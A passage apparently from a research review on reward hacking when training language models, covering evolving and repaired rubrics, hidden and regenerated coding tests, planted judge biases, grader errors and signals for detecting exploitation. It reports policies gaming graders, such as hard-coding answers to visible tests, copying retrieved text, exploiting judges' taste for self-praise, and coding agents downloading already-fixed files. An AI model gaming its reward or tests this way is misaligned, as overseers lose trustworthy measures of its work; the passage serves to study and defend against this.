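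At each training step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt. The rubric writer receives the prompt, the responses and the current criteria, and returns new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative criteria penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. A judge then scores the responses on each criterion. To limit computation, the code deletes added criteria on which all the responses got the same score, and keeps a fixed number of the remaining ones, choosing those on which the scores differ most.

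Without the evolving criteria, the model's average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. This supports the method but doesn't show how much of the gain came from blocking exploits, because the new criteria also added facts that the policy had found in its searches, and better facts in a rubric can help by themselves. In a separate comparison of fixed rubrics, criteria based on an initial search led to an average score of 56.7 after 500 steps, compared with 55.6 for criteria written without a search.

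Shao and colleagues also tried replacing the two GPT models that normally wrote the criteria and judged the responses with Qwen3-8B, the model from which the policy had started. The policy still gained 4.4 points after 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. It may also have learned to exploit weaknesses that it shared with its judge, since a rise in the benchmark average does not rule this out.

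Yang and colleagues instead repair the rubric before training, using the attack-and-repair method mentioned earlier. An attack counts only if the flawed answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms that the flaw is serious. The system accepts a repair only if the flawed answer then loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still intact. It repeats this for up to seven rounds, stopping early if several rounds in a row bring no improvement.

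On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for the original rubrics and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers. The repaired rubrics had few extra criteria (on one benchmark, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66), so most of the benefit came from better criteria.

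A rubric repaired in advance stays the same during training, so rewards remain comparable and the developer makes the repairs only once. But the repairs depend on the attacker correctly predicting what the policy will do. Evolving rubrics respond to the policy's actual behavior, but only after that behavior has appeared. The two methods can be combined, and it seems sensible to repair the obvious gaps before training and watch for new ones during it. Both depend on a model that can recognize a bad answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes by their quality judge can end up in the repaired rubric.

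The evidence that repairing rubrics reduces reward hacking is also indirect. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in every comparison that corrected for length or style. This suggests that their advantage didn't come merely from longer or more heavily formatted answers, but these comparisons don't measure how often the policies exploited the rubric.

### Hidden and newly generated software tests

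In coding tasks, the scorer is usually a set of software tests. Each one runs the program on an input and compares the output with the expected result. If the policy can see the tests, or is scored on the same ones often enough, it can learn to pass them without solving the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this overfitting among the ways coding agents earn undeserved rewards.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and the visible tests use 2, 3, 4 and 9. A program that answers "prime" only for 2 and 3 passes all four. A developer can catch it with hidden tests, or with new tests for every attempt. A generator makes new tests by picking random inputs and running a reference solution to get the expected outputs.

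The faulty program is more likely to be caught if there are more new tests. It is wrong about only 166 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, because most numbers are not prime. It would pass ten random tests about 16 percent of the time, and 50 random tests about 0.01 percent. A generator that included more primes would catch it with fewer tests.

New inputs can't correct a mistake in the reference solution, because the expected answers still come from it. If the reference wrongly counts 1 as prime, every new test that uses 1 as an input will fail a correct program and reward one that makes the same mistake.

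Hidden tests help detect reward hacking as well as prevent it. However, *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary bug. Its monitor therefore reads the program along with both sets of tests, and reports cheating only if the program copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that could not work more generally.

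Agents that work in real software projects can also copy an existing solution. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, describes agents that were supposed to repair a bug but downloaded a later version of the file that already contained the fix. Others could recover the solution from files left over from building the test environment. The developers also found many exploits that they had not seen during training and that their usual cleanup did not remove.

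A copied fix is correct, so it passes the visible tests, the hidden tests and any new tests the developer might generate, all of which check what the program does and not how the agent obtained it. The MiMo developers responded partly by preparing the environments more carefully. *The Verification Horizon* describes a second language model that monitors the agent's actions during training. These measures address the cause more directly than changing the tests does. To find out how much changing the tests adds, a developer could train one model on fixed tests and another on new tests at every step, with equally clean environments, and compare them on a third set of tests.

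### Planted biases and real grading errors

Shared flaws are hard to study in ordinary training, because nobody knows all the flaws a grader has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by planting one. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is

J_biased = J_unbiased + αb.

J_unbiased is an ordinary judge's score for the response. A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the response has a certain irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. The researchers can track the two parts separately and see when training begins to optimize for the bonus.

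They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on instruction-following and medical prompts. The reward in each run had one of four planted biases, which favored particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a certain format. In six of the eight runs, the biased reward kept rising while the unbiased score fell or stalled. The table shows when this began. The odds ratio compares how common the favored feature was among good and poor responses in the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was less common among the good responses.

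| Planted bias | Prompts | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |

On both kinds of prompts, the policy found a bias sooner if good responses already tended to have the feature. In the two runs without hacking, the model may have produced the favored feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

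CHERRL uses the same planted bias throughout a run, so it doesn't test rotation, but its results help predict when rotation would work. If only one of five alternating judges had the bias, the average bonus would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Wang and colleagues tried bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that hacking began sooner with larger ones. Once it had begun, the format shortcut spread at almost the same speed whatever the size of the bonus. Rotation would probably delay a model's discovery of a bias, but it might not prevent it.

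Rotating judges can remove the incentive to use a trick only if the trick lowers the other judges' scores. In the earlier example, the trick that raised one judge's score lost 2 points with each of the others. But adding a word that one judge favors to a good answer may leave the other four judges' scores unchanged, in which case the policy still gains by using it.

The planted biases differed in how much harm they caused. Training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4 on the medical benchmark that also supplied the training prompts. Training with the bias toward particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with the bias toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1. If self-praise made answers noticeably worse, other judges would be more likely to penalize it, so rotation should work better against self-praise than against the use of particular words.

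Real graders have many flaws at once. To measure how training exploits them, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly accepted in the last 25 steps and calculated the share that all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 percent on science prompts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

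The two graders made much the same kinds of mistakes, which suggests that alternating between them would leave some errors in place, though they may not have made those mistakes on the same responses. Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted a criterion in 10.3 percent of its medical verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8 percent. If a developer gave credit only when both accepted, and their mistakes were independent, the error rate would be below 1 percent. If GPT-4o mini also made every mistake that GPT-OSS-120B made, the rate would be 4.8 percent, the same as using GPT-OSS-120B alone. Measuring this overlap would take little work and would help developers choose graders for an ensemble or a rotation.

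A gap in the rubric affects every grader that uses it. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, and only 8.6 percent to checks for errors or unwanted content. This may explain the reversal described earlier, in which strong judges preferred the trained model only when they used the rubric. Developers need to change the criteria to fix this problem, because rotating those judges through training would not have helped much when they all followed the same rubric.

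### Rewards that change during training

When the scorer changes, developers can no longer use the training reward to track progress. Suppose a response meets four of five equally weighted criteria and scores 80 percent. If the rubric writer adds three criteria that the response fails, its score drops to 50 percent. Comparisons within a group remain fair because all the responses are graded with the same rubric, but a falling reward curve might reflect a worse policy or a stricter rubric. A developer can find out which by regrading saved responses from earlier steps with the new rubric, much as evaluators can use old models to link two forms of a benchmark. Even then, a higher reward may not mean a better model, since Shao and colleagues found that runs with higher training rewards did not always do better on their benchmarks.

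A developer also has to decide how often to change the scorer. A policy trained against one judge for several hundred steps has time to find and exploit that judge's biases. In CHERRL, hacking began as early as step 68, so a rotation every 200 steps would have been too slow for some biases. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that switching to a better judge afterward may not be enough for the policy to recover. Changing judges at every step avoids this problem but requires the developer to keep them all available.

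Alternatively, a developer could change the scorer when there are signs of exploitation. Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for these signs in the training logs without seeing the separate parts of the reward. In five of the six runs with hacking, its estimate of when the hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference point. In the format run, where the shortcut spread slowly, its estimate was 82 steps late. The logs of an ordinary run may be harder to interpret because several biases can be present at once.

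Mahmoud and colleagues describe a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap normally shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' scores peaked, while the training grader's scores were still rising. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training or switch graders. It can't detect omissions in the rubric, since it measures only how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes with the rubric.

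Deleting old criteria can allow old faults to return. Suppose the rubric writer adds a penalty for copying text and the policy stops copying. All the responses now get the same score on that criterion, so a system like DR Tulu's deletes it. This does no harm as long as the responses tie. But if the policy starts copying again, nothing penalizes it until the rubric writer notices and adds the criterion back. DR Tulu's permanent initial criteria protect against this only if they cover the same fault. A developer could also keep a list of deleted criteria and occasionally check a random few, which would require some extra grading.
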